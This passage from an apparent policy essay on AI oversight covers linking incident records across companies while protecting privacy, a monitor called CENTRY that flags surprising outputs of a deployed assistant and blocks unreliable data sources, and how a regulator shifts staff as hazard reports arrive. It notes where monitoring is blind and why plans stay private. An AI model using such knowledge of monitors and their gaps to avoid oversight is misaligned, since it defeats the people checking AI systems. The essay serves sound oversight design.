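Records reveal more when they are linked. A chat about an illness may be anonymous in a developer's log, but it stops being anonymous when someone links it to a clinic's record of a 10:15 appointment. A government that can link sessions to names could also identify its critics or journalists' sources.

Keeping all the reports in one place creates another danger, because they would describe weaknesses that companies haven't yet fixed, and anyone who stole them could exploit those weaknesses. Stein and colleagues warn that information about misuse can help the people responsible for it.

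An exchange can avoid much of this by leaving the records with the companies that hold them. It would send out a narrow question, such as which accounts contacted a certain address between 2:10 and 2:20. A company with no match would answer only "no". A company with a match would preserve the relevant log and release it only to an investigator with legal authority. Every question should refer to a reported incident, and an outside auditor should be able to read the list of questions.

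This design is slower, and it is bad at finding problems nobody has reported. To find those, a monitor can use totals, such as refused requests per month in each sector. Totals for small groups can still identify people, so companies should leave out or combine any group below a minimum size.

Companies also worry that opponents will use candid reports against them in court, and Wei and Heim cite evidence that firms fearing lawsuits may keep fewer records. A rule that protects reports should therefore also require companies to keep logs, so that they can't protect themselves by having nothing to report. Complete secrecy would go too far, because drug regulators that promised it have faced conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

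### A model that looks for the source of a risk

Software could eventually be trained on joined records to estimate where a risk comes from. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a model that monitors one AI system in use and estimates whether trouble is likely to come from the system's data, hardware or model. These are parts of a single system and don't correspond to the three monitoring targets of developers, compute and deployments. "Hardware" here means things like the memory and computing power available to that system.

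CENTRY's inputs are what the system receives, what it does in response and any corrections already made. It doesn't need access to the system's inner workings. It repeats four steps:

1. It predicts how likely different responses are.
2. It compares the actual response with the prediction. The "surprise" is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability it had given to that response.
3. It updates an estimate of the risk from each part. Each estimate is a bell curve with a mean and a spread, which CENTRY turns into a rating between 0 and 1.
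4. It adjusts its own settings and uses the updated estimates as the starting point for the next round.

If a part's rating exceeds its limit, CENTRY corrects that part, for example by blocking a data source.

In the paper's example, an assistant gives doctors information about medicines. When asked about taking two medicines together, it confidently replies that no special review is needed. CENTRY had assigned a 96% probability to a cautious answer and only 4% to this kind of answer. The surprise is −ln(0.04), or about 3.2, which is above the limit of 2.5, so CENTRY flags the answer for investigation.

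The updated estimates have means of 0.50 for data, −0.57 for hardware and −0.45 for the model, each with a spread of 0.25. The rating is the probability that the true value is above zero:

- data: Φ(0.50 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.98
- hardware: Φ(−0.57 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.01
- model: Φ(−0.45 ÷ 0.25) ≈ 0.04

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. Only the data rating exceeds its limit of 0.3. CENTRY blocks an unreliable source and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. CENTRY predicts that the data rating will then fall to 0.02.

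Banerjee and Raju invented all these numbers, including the means that point to the data, so the example illustrates the arithmetic but can't show that CENTRY would find the right cause. They haven't tested CENTRY on a real system. They prove many mathematical guarantees, but each depends on conditions that someone would have to check for every system, such as accurate estimates of the chance of exceeding a limit.

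CENTRY can learn without examples in which evidence supports a particular cause, but such examples would help tie its three estimates to data, hardware and the model. According to the paper, there may be few of them at first. A cause may also lie outside the three categories. For instance, when a faulty test setup gave Anthropic's models internet access, the setup was part of the cause, but CENTRY would have had to attribute the risk to data, hardware or the model. For now, CENTRY is more useful as a description of what good evidence would make possible than as a tool for a regulator.

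### When to move staff

A regulator doesn't need CENTRY's software to use its basic idea, which is to update an estimate as evidence arrives. For example, the regulator with ten teams had a hedged plan that assigned 4.3 to developers, 2.8 to compute and 2.9 to deployments. It thought two distributions of hazards across developers, compute and deployments were equally likely: 70%, 20% and 10%, or 20%, 20% and 60%.

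Over the next three months, outsiders report four new hazards. Joined records show that one first appeared at a developer and three in deployments. The probability of that sequence is 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.0007 under the developer-heavy spread and 0.2 × 0.6³ = 0.0432 under the other spread. The regulator would become 98% sure that most hazards appear first in deployments, and the best split would change to 2.3, 2.0 and 5.8.

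That would be an overreaction, because outsiders see much more of deployments than of developers. If they are five times more likely to report a hazard in a deployment than elsewhere, the regulator should multiply the deployment shares by five and rescale each spread to 100%. The developer-heavy spread then predicts that 50% of outside reports will concern developers and 36% deployments. The other predicts 6% and 88%. The two probabilities become about 0.023 and 0.040, so the regulator should be only 64% sure. The best split is then 3.8, 2.4 and 3.8 teams, so the regulator should move about one team instead of three.

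Other signals can also justify a move:

| Signal | Where to move effort |
|---|---|
| Reports from many victims match one developer's agents | To that developer |
| An open-weight model gains a dangerous ability first found at a frontier developer | From developers to victims, banks and other places where misuse shows |
| A developer refuses access, or someone has altered its logs | To records that others hold, such as cloud traffic and victims' logs |
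| Customer checks or power use point to large computing jobs that nobody can explain | To compute |
| Outsiders keep finding problems first in one place | To that place, after allowing for how much outsiders can see there |
| A year of random checks finds almost nothing | Away from that place, but never to zero |

Reviewing targets only once a year is too slow, since open-weight models have recently matched the best closed ones within about four to seven months. But three months of reports may contain only a handful of cases, so the regulator shouldn't redraw the whole plan every quarter. It could move at most one of its ten teams at each quarterly review and reconsider the full division of teams once a year. So that serious incidents don't have to wait for a review, it could also keep one team free to go anywhere within a day, and decide after six weeks whether to make the move permanent.

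The head of the agency should decide whether to move staff between the three units, with advice from an outside adviser who has seen the joined records. The heads of the units should present the evidence but not make the decision, because each will tend to see good reasons to keep their own staff. The decision should include a prediction, such as "the new team will find at least three unreported hazards in deployments by June", and the next review should start by checking it. If the team has found none, then before moving anyone again the regulator should ask whether the hazards are rare or the team lacks access.

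The regulator could publish how it divided its staff last year and its rules for moving them. It should keep the current plan private, because fraudsters could use it to choose a place nobody is watching.
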